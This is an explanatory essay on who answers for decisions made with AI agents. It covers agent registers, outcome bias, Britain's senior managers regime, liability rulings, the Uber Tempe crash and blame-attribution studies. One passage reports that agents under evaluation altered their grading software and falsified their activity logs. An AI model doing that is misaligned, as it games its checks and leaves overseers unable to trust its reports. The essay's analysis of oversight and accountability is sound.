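Funding the cement also sets AI agents to work, and they may still be running after the person who started them has moved to another job. An agent keeps its instruction but not the reason someone gave it. *Who Can Say No?* therefore proposes a register of agents. The agent that searches for additives might have this entry:

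- **Owner:** the cement team leader.
- **Purpose, in the owner's words:** "Find additives that let cement set at minus ten degrees."
- **Permissions:** run simulations, and order approved substances costing up to $500.
- **Expiry date:** 31 March, when the agent stops unless the owner renews it.

Because of the expiry date, someone has to decide to keep the agent, which would otherwise run until somebody remembered to switch it off. In a 2026 survey that the paper cites, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents, and only about a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the paper treats the figures as rough.

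The agent should not write the record of its own actions. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating altered the software that graded them and falsified their activity logs. The paper proposes that the system monitoring the agent keep the log instead, just as traders do not settle their own trades.

An organisation's register covers only its own agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that failures can arise between agents of different organisations, where no single organisation's controls reach. Suppose the company's purchasing agent asks a chemical supplier's sales agent for something cheaper, and the sales agent offers a substance with the same trade name but a different composition. The company can look up who owns the purchasing agent, but it needs a contract with the supplier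 to find out who owns the sales agent.

### Judging the decision by what she knew

Suppose the cement sets in the cold as planned, but builders will not pay for it, the company loses its $1 million, and the sealants chemist turns out to have been right. The board then has to decide whether the director chose badly.

*Who Can Say No?* would have the board review the decision, not the outcome. The board would ask whether she disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against her critics. She did answer the chemist's warning, and two builders' offer to test samples was a fair reason to proceed. If she had ignored the warning, the record would count against her even if the cement had been very profitable.

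Judging by outcomes alone would also encourage bad choices. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Suppose the director is choosing between the cement, which costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of earning $10 million, and an improved tile adhesive, which costs the same and has a 90% chance of earning $1.5 million. The cement's expected profit is $2 million and the adhesive's is $350,000, so the cement is the better choice for a company that can afford to lose the money, although it will fail seven times in ten. A director who expects to lose her post after a failure will choose the adhesive.

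People judging a decision find it hard to ignore the outcome, even when they think they should. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested this in five experiments with students, reported in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Participants read either that he survived or that he died, and knew they had all the relevant information the physician had. They rated the decision more highly when he survived.

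In other experiments, participants rated a decision-maker as more competent, or were more willing to let that person decide for them, after a good outcome. When they judged gambles for money, even the outcome of the rejected option influenced them. Similarly, the director's choice of cement may look worse if a competitor gets rich from the battery separator. The participants Baron and Hershey asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but outcomes still did. This may be partly because an outcome makes the arguments on one side more noticeable, as the patient's death draws attention to the 8% risk.

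In 2023 Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 692 people and again found the bias. The materials company could reduce it by removing the last row of the record before sending it to an outside reviewer, who would then judge the choice knowing only what the director knew at the time. Telling board members to disregard the result is unlikely to be enough, since the students showed the bias even though they already believed they should disregard it.

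### The case for judging by results

The students knew everything relevant that the physician knew, but a board rarely knows as much as its research director. She helps to write the record and could leave out a third failed frost test or choose a timid challenger, but she can't change the sales figures. In a later paper, *Judgment by Outcomes* (1992), Hershey and Baron accepted that an outcome can be reasonable evidence about a decision when the person judging it lacks other information. The economist Bengt Holmström had argued in 1979, on a related point, that when an employer can't observe how hard someone works, that person's pay should depend on any measure that gives more information about their effort, including results that are partly luck.

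The difficulty is that one result carries little information. Suppose 40% of a careful director's projects succeed, compared with 20% of a careless one's, and the board begins with even odds on which kind it has. Each success multiplies the odds that she is careful by 0.4/0.2, or 2. Each failure multiplies them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the odds are therefore

2^s × 0.75^f

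| What the board sees | Probability that she is careful |
|---|---|
| One project, which fails | 43% |
| Twelve projects, of which two succeed | 18% |
| Twelve projects, of which five succeed | 81% |

A board that dismissed her after one failure would be acting on a change from 50% to 43%. It would learn much more from a year's worth of projects. But the calculation holds only if the projects succeed or fail independently, and a slump in construction could make the cement, the sealant and the adhesive all fail. Some results will also take years.

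If the director has recorded her estimate of each project's chance of success, the board can judge her by results without punishing her for taking risks. If she gave the cement a 30% chance and it fails, her estimate may still have been right. But among all the projects she gave a 30% chance, about three in ten should succeed. If only one in ten does, she is too optimistic or has copied the AI system's estimates without checking them.

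A good procedure can also become a formality. A director could invite an objection to every project, answer each one neatly and still choose badly for years, and a board that looked only at her records would keep praising her. The board should judge a single project mainly by its record, and the director's overall performance partly by several years of results. It should also review the records of some successful projects. If it reads them only after failures, it will miss cases where she ignored a toxicology report and the project succeeded by luck.

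### Britain's regime for senior managers

British financial regulators already hold individuals to account for taking reasonable steps. After the crisis of 2008, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime followed in 2016, first for banks and later for insurers and most other financial firms. It works roughly like this:

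1. Regulators approve people for senior posts.
2. A statement of responsibilities sets out what each senior manager answers for. The firm must assign certain duties from a list in the regulators' rules, such as complying with the rules on outsourcing.
3. Each senior manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business follows the rules.
4. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area, but must show that the manager did not take the steps one could reasonably expect from a person in that post.

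Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but moved the burden of proof to the regulators before that provision took effect. Managers still have good reason to keep records at the time, since these are the best evidence of what they did.

The closest case to the research director's position is that of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new IT platform in April 2018. A supplier in the group of TSB's Spanish parent, Sabadell, ran the platform. According to a news release from the Bank of England, the data moved successfully but the platform immediately failed. The problems affected every branch and a significant proportion of TSB's 5.2 million customers, and the bank did not return to normal until December.

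TSB's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, was responsible for its compliance with the outsourcing rules and had assured the board that the supplier was ready. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, found that he had not ensured that TSB kept reassessing the supplier's ability and capacity, or that it obtained sufficient assurance from the supplier. He had also given too little thought to whether to investigate further before reassuring the board. These failings breached the rule on reasonable steps, which Norton Rose Fulbright's *IT migration and outsourcing lessons from the latest SMCR enforcement case* (2023) identifies as Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2.

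In April 2023 the regulator fined Abarca £81,620, reduced by 30% from £116,600 because he agreed to settle. TSB had already been fined £48.65 million and had paid £32.7 million to customers who lost out. The company bore nearly all the cost, but Abarca still had to answer for his own part in the failure.

The regulator's findings concern what Abarca did before the migration, which is consistent with judging decisions rather than outcomes. The outcome still mattered, because his assurance would probably have attracted little attention if the platform had worked. The penalty also came five years after the migration, and it was for how he oversaw a supplier, not for choosing to move the bank to a new platform. The regime is therefore more useful as a model for judging a named person than for choosing which decision to make that person accountable for.

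If the research director tells the board that the vendor has tested its model for chemical hazards, she should have seen the tests or had someone competent examine them. If she relied only on the vendor's written assurance that the model is safe, she would be in much the same position as Abarca.

### Whether the regime changed conduct

In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on individual behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the firms were reporting on their own behaviour to their regulator and the survey had no comparison group.

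Regulators have penalised very few people. Abarca's fine was the second for a senior manager in the regime's first seven years. The first was in 2018, when Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, had to pay £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. The small number of fines doesn't show whether managers are taking more care or have little to fear. *Who Can Say No?* observes that a regulator's warning has little force if the recipient knows that an order will never follow. But managers may worry about an investigation or a refused promotion as much as a fine, and the first two leave little public trace.

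It is also unclear how the regime applies to AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* reports that regulators considered whether the existing rules were enough, and that respondents to their consultation thought they were. Many of the respondents would have had to follow any new rules, so they had an interest in giving that answer. The regulators created no senior post for AI. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, a guide from the recruitment firm FD Capital, explains that accountability falls on the managers whose statements of responsibilities already cover the areas where a firm uses AI. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mainly on the head of operations. That person may know whether an AI system works, but someone else probably decided what the firm should use it to pursue.

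In the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), Members of Parliament asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain by the end of the year how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs 'AI Stress Tests' for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). The FCA replied in April by pointing to the senior managers regime and a 2024 update on AI (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026).

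The FCA met the deadline, publishing the guidance on 19 October 2026 as *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) lists the guidance's three main subjects as governance and accountability, the treatment of consumers, and operational resilience. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, said the guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

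Managers may soon learn more from penalties. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms, and that lawyers expect enforcement to follow. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator reminded firms in late November that obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents. A manager can't defend a breach by blaming an AI agent, but may still not know how much checking counts as reasonable.

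### Who pays when someone is hurt

Abarca answered for his conduct and TSB compensated the customers. Most law on harm from AI concerns compensation, and it usually reaches companies:

| Ruling, law or contract | Whom it reaches | Does it name an individual? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | The company whose chatbot misled a customer | No |
| German ruling on Google (2026) | The company that publishes AI summaries | No |
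| California's AB 316 | Any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI | No, though a defendant could be a person |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software makers, and sometimes importers and others | No |
| AI vendors' terms | Whoever accepted them | Only if a person accepted them on their own account |

In the Canadian case, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction afterwards, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. A British Columbia tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate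 and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. Moffatt got his money without learning who had put the chatbot on the website or who had checked its answers.

A German court took a similar approach to Google's AI search summaries in June 2026. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court held Google liable, treated the summaries as an expression of the company's business activities, and rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. If other courts follow this reasoning, a company that publishes AI-written text will find it hard to blame readers for believing it.

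When someone sues over harm from AI, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The defendant is not automatically liable and can still dispute what caused the injury, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to someone else's fault. If gas from the additive injured a technician in California, neither the vendor nor the materials company could escape a claim merely by saying that the agents chose the additive.

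The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further because an injured person does not have to prove that anyone was careless. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. The claimant must generally prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. However, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can sometimes presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the claimant to prove one.

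A customer's worker burned by the cement could therefore claim against the materials company as the cement's manufacturer. A laboratory technician might be able to claim against the AI vendor if a defect in its software caused the gas leak. The materials company could not use the directive to recover the money it lost on the project, because only individuals can claim compensation under it.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in liability for AI agents remain, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

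Vendors' contracts shift responsibility towards their customers. Treude found that OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate the output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. Replit and Cursor, which make AI coding tools, require users to cover certain losses or claims from their use of the service. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over its output, but withdraws it if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. The materials company could therefore lose that protection if an engineer turns off a filter to get more adventurous proposals, so the decision record should state who changed the setting and why.

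These terms bind only the vendor and its customer, and cannot take away an injured person's rights under the EU directive. If the vendor's software injures the technician, he can claim against the vendor even if the materials company agreed to these terms. The company may find it harder to recover its own losses.

A contract can also put these responsibilities on an individual by accident. If the director runs the 400 proposals through her own consumer account because the company's system is slow, she has accepted the vendor's terms herself. The company should forbid this and provide an account under a contract it has negotiated. Otherwise the vendor could claim costs from her that the company meant to bear.

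## Checking whether the named person decides or only takes the blame

A company can keep a careful decision record, pay for every injury and still put the wrong name on its choices. The record may name the research director as the person who chose the cement project, even though the chief executive picked it or the director had no time to read the list she signed. The board, an auditor or a regulator needs a way to tell whether she made the choice. The best-documented example of how this goes wrong is a road accident.

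### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*), the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology. Elish notes that this can happen by accident, so a reviewer can identify a moral crumple zone without showing that anyone intended it.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off the pumps cooling the reactor because their instruments suggested too much water was flowing. Newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, and the managers had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

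Safety rules can also cause the person to take the blame. According to Elish, regulators treat an aircraft's autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over in an emergency. If the plane then crashes, only the pilot can have failed under that rule. Similarly, if a company considers its AI system sound as long as the director can refuse its proposals, it will treat every bad project as her mistake.

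### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to then delay hard braking for one second, in case of a false alarm and to let the driver act.

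Vasquez had been looking down for about five seconds. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash.

She therefore had some control, but other people had made most of the decisions that left Herzberg's safety to her:

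| Decision | Who made it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| To look at a phone instead of the road | Vasquez | Nobody was watching when the software failed |
| To switch off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests | Uber | The car lost a backup that might have prevented the crash or softened it |
| To test without software that expected people to cross away from crosswalks | Uber | The car could not anticipate what Herzberg did |
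| To replace two operators per car with one | Uber | Uber could run more cars, and nobody sat beside the driver |
| To review few of the videos from the cameras facing the drivers | Uber | Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked hers |

Uber had removed the second operator about five months earlier. Competitors such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise used two, as Fortune (2019) reported.

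The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law the NTSB does not assign blame, so prosecutors had to decide whom to charge.

Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, took the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. She returned the case so the local office could consider other charges. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, according to a 2019 Fortune report. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts that prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded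 guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyers replied that Uber had made an accident inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee. They also disputed the facts, saying she had been looking at a work messaging program while the show played on another phone.

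Watching television while supervising a two-tonne test car is careless whatever the employer has done. But people reliably stop paying attention when they monitor a machine that rarely fails, an effect the NTSB calls automation complacency. Uber had direct evidence of this, having caught 18 drivers breaking its rule on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Vasquez deserved blame for ignoring the road, and she was also a moral crumple zone for the people who had decided to rely on one bored driver. A reviewer who finds the named person at fault therefore still has to check whether others were at fault too.

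Uber's changes after the crash show who had control. The company put a second operator back in the cars, installed cameras that alert a supervisor when a driver looks away, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and cut the top test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. Vasquez could not have ordered any of these changes. A register that listed her as answerable for the car would have been accurate, but it would have left out whoever chose the direction by deciding to test with one operator.

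### How people divide blame between a human and a machine

Tempe is a single case, but psychologists have tested whether people generally tend to blame the human. Edmond Awad and colleagues released an early study as *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) and published it in 2020. Participants read about fatal crashes of cars with two drivers, one of whom could correct the other. When both drivers failed to prevent the death, participants blamed them about equally if both were human or both were machines, but consistently blamed the machine less if the other driver was human.

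In a later experiment by Matija Franklin and colleagues, however, people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Who gets more blame seems to depend on whether observers compare two members of a team or two separate drivers.

Office work with AI is closer to the team. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, ran four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read that a two-member team at a lender had made a harmful mistake, without learning which member had caused it. The team consisted of either two employees or one employee and an AI system. Participants then divided the responsibility on a scale of 100 points:

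| Mistake | Whose share participants judged | Share when paired with an AI | Share when paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Their own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| Serious lending misconduct | Another employee's | 65.6 | 51.4 |
| Filing error | Another employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| Irresponsible lending | Their own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeated) | Another employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
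| Discriminatory lending (repeated) | Their own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

The human's share was 7 to 14 points higher when they worked with an AI instead of a colleague, even when people were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants saw the AI as less free to choose, which helped to explain the shift, while beliefs about whether it had a mind did not. If perceived freedom does contribute to the effect, the effect might shrink or reverse for AI agents that people see as acting on their own initiative.

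All the scenarios concerned bank loans, the researchers did not register their analysis in advance, and participants risked nothing when they divided points on a screen. The experiments still suggest that colleagues may hold the research director responsible for more than her share simply because the other member of her team is software. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result. When humans and AI systems swapped roles in stories about a crime, such as hacking banks for money, participants judged the human to be more of a cause and more to blame.

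People sometimes blame the AI itself, which creates another problem because a court has to assign that blame to somebody else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself. Of those who passed the attention checks, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

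One participant's answers about the manuscript show what could happen to the AI's share:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| If the company took over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| If every share grew in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Once the AI was out of the case, the company's share of the blame fell and the victim's and user's shares rose, even though the company had chosen to deploy the AI. Participants had blamed the AI in 97 answers. In 73% of these, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Part of that is rescaling, and counting only increases that were more than proportional lowers the figure to 27%.

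A real jury hears witnesses and argues for hours, so these percentages may not carry over to a courtroom. Participants had also answered questions about whether each party had a duty to prevent the harm and was able to. When one party ranked above another on these questions, participants gave it at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. People do consider duty and ability when given the facts, so a decision record that states what the director could and could not control may protect her better than an appeal for fairness after the accident.

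### Workers who explain what they did not decide

Most people who work with AI will never face a jury, but some already answer for decisions they do not make, like the bank staff who have to explain loan refusals. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed those staff and others, 16 workers in all, and watched them use their employers' AI systems. They sorted these systems into three roles, each of which has a counterpart at the materials company:

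| Role of the AI | At the workplaces studied | The research director in the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Doctors weigh its suggestions and make the final call | She compares the proposals and can refuse any of them |
| Arbiter | It approves or refuses loans, and bank staff explain the result | The company funds the top three automatically, and she explains them to the board |
| Manager | Its schedule or recommendation is the default, and staff must justify departing from it | She may choose another project, but only if she defends the change to the chief executive |

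The bank staff had become what Lee and colleagues call explainers-of-record. One loan officer had two customers who were friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and he could only tell them that he didn't know why and was sorry. By contrast, a doctor could override the system as an ordinary part of the job. A recruiting director whose system acted as a manager could also override it, but usually went along with it unless someone had a very strong reason to object.

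A job title doesn't show which of these arrangements is in place. A materials company could call its director the "decision owner" under all three, but she would be deciding freely only under the first. The arrangement can also change unannounced, for example when a chief executive begins to ask why she departed from the ranking but never why she followed it.

Interviews with sixteen people cannot show how common each role is. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that nearly every role in the study appears in only one industry, so the bank staff's frustrations might come from banking rather than from the AI's position. The researchers did not interview the designers, the customers or the people who decided to adopt the systems, any of whom might have described the arrangement differently.

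A longer study found something similar in banking, recruitment and biotechnology. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić reported on their several years of fieldwork in Harvard Business Review in July 2026. As SmarterArticles summarises it, employers expected workers to "communicate, justify, and defend the AI-generated decisions they did not make." Having to explain such decisions tended to push workers into deferring to the AI if they had no chance to go on learning from the people who heard the explanations.

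This suggests that explaining a decision is useful practice for someone who can change the next one. If a technician tells the director that the solvent monitors give false readings, the director can use this when she rewrites the ranking rule, but if she has no say over the rule, she can only learn to defend it more smoothly.

### The school strike in Minab

Outsiders often cannot tell who controlled a decision because the evidence is secret. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the American military used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

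The cause is disputed. Press accounts citing American officials point to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

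These statements could all be true at once. An officer might have made the final decision using software that worked as designed and information about the site that was years out of date. So even if we know that a human approved the strike, we know little about whether that person could have discovered that the building was a school. We also can't work out from the total number of targets how long anyone spent on each, because the number of people approving them is not public.

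A useful inquiry would establish who put the building on the list, how old the intelligence was, who received the warnings and who had the power to remove a target. Without those answers, calling the approving officer either the culprit or a moral crumple zone would be a guess.

### Whether everyone should share the responsibility

Some writers conclude from cases like these that it is a mistake to look for one responsible person. According to SmarterArticles, a paper in the journal Digital Society warns of a "responsibility cascade" in automated workflows. One model drafts a plan, another retrieves the data and a tool carries out the transaction, and a little moral responsibility is lost at each step. The usual proposal is to share responsibility among the developers who build a system, the organisations that deploy it and the people who use it. The September 2026 article on the panel of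 AI experts recommended both this and naming a human.

The usual reply is that when everyone shares a duty, nobody takes responsibility for it, and Uber's testing programme is a good example. Uber encouraged its drivers to report their own violations and those of their colleagues. It had cameras in the cars and 16 supervisors in Tempe for 254 drivers. Its head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, but no experience of safety management. Many people could have noticed that Vasquez watched her phone, but no colleague reported her, and her supervisor did not mention having reviewed any video of her.

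However, a search for one culprit would have missed other parties' share of the responsibility. The NTSB made recommendations to Uber, to Arizona, to the federal road safety agency and to an association of state motor vehicle officials. If it had blamed only Vasquez, Uber might have hired a more attentive driver and left the emergency braking off. An organisation can avoid both failures by naming who is responsible for each part of the work, such as setting the number of operators, designing the braking and watching the videos.

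Medieval English law had separate rules for dogs, foxes and wolves, and a Harvard group would classify AI agents in a similar way, making whoever really controls an agent liable for it. The idea is sensible, but people would have disagreed about who controlled the car in Tempe. Vasquez had her foot near the brake, while Uber had decided what the car would do if she didn't press it.

Misplaced blame also does less harm when the director answers for her choice and the company pays for injuries. Suppose a technician suffers an injury worth $100,000, and a jury puts 50% of the fault on the director, 40% on the company and 10% on him. If each party pays only its own share, he can collect $40,000 from the company and must pursue the director personally for $50,000. If the company also pays the director's share, he can collect $90,000 from it. Then, if the jury blames the director too much because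 she is the nearest human, neither she nor the technician loses money, although the jury could still reduce his compensation by blaming him.

Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons why the deploying company should absorb the AI's share too. A company already pays for its employees' mistakes and should not avoid that cost by replacing them with software. It can also insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. They suggest a narrow legal rule that would let a victim collect full compensation from anyone who deployed or used generative AI without reasonable care. Since that rule would cover users, the company should promise in writing to pay any claim against the director for work she did in that role.

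This combination works only if the person who answers for the choices is the one who made them. The Tempe case was a rough version of it, since Uber paid the family and Vasquez answered in court. It was unsatisfactory because she answered for the last step and nobody answered in the same way for the earlier choices. Paying can even make a scapegoat more attractive to a company, which can then settle quietly while the public argues about an employee.

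### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can use five questions to test whether the named person really decides. To answer them, the reviewer should check logs and ask colleagues as well as the named person, who may be too loyal or frightened to say that someone else decides.

**Has the person ever refused?** *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) proposes that companies track the override rate, which is how often people overrule an AI agent. The reviewer should also ask what happened after each refusal. A restaurant worker interviewed by Lee and colleagues said that staff ignored the scheduling system until someone came to check on them, complied for a while and then went back to their own way. If the chief executive reinstates every project the director turns down, her refusals mean little. A reviewer who relies on this question can wrongly fault a director who has had no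 good reason to refuse, or wrongly credit one who turns down a weak proposal each quarter to look independent.

**Could they have stopped it?** Koch and Wellbrock include a named owner and a kill switch among the minimum controls for an agent, though they report no trials of their proposed framework. A reviewer can test the switch by asking the director, on an ordinary day, to halt the cement agents, then timing how long they take to stop ordering chemicals. But a working switch isn't enough, since Vasquez had a working brake. The drill tests whether the director can stop the agents when told to, but not whether she would notice the danger herself or dare to act on it.

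**Did they set the goal?** The reviewer can look for the earliest version of the instruction to the AI system and find out who could edit it. Vasquez, for example, had not decided how many people should sit in the car or what its software should do in an emergency. But the instruction may not show who chose the goal. The director could have typed in a goal that the chief executive dictated, or written one so loose, such as "find profitable materials", that the choice is left to the system.

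**How long did each approval take?** A person who gives 600 approvals in eight hours spends at most 48 seconds on each, on average. That is enough time to check a repeat order for sand but far too little to judge a new solvent. The average can mislead, because the person might spend 10 seconds on each of 590 routine orders and have about 38 minutes for each of the 10 that matter. Long times don't prove careful review either, since someone might leave every proposal open for half an hour and read none of them. The reviewer should look at the times for the riskiest items and ask the person to explain one or two of those decisions from memory. She must also know how many people shared the work, because ten approvers would have had eight minutes for each item.

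**Who does the name protect?** The reviewer can imagine removing the name and ask whose decisions people would then examine. If the answer is the chief executive, who chose the vendor and refused to pay for a second chemist, the director's name may be shielding the executive. Past failures are good evidence, so the reviewer can check who lost a post or a bonus after the last one, and who had made the decisions that the company later reversed. This question can make a reviewer too suspicious, because naming the person who actually chose can also suit powerful people. It can also miss protection that leaves no trace, such as a private promise to find the director another job if she keeps quiet.

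The answers will often conflict. Vasquez could have stopped the car but had no part in setting up the test, while the loan officers could not reverse a refusal, had no part in setting up the system, and still had to face the customers. The reviewer should then recommend changing what the named person is answerable for. Uber could have recorded Vasquez as answerable for watching the road and an executive for testing with one operator. A bank can describe its loan officer as the person who explains a refusal, and give the customer the name of somebody who can reverse it.
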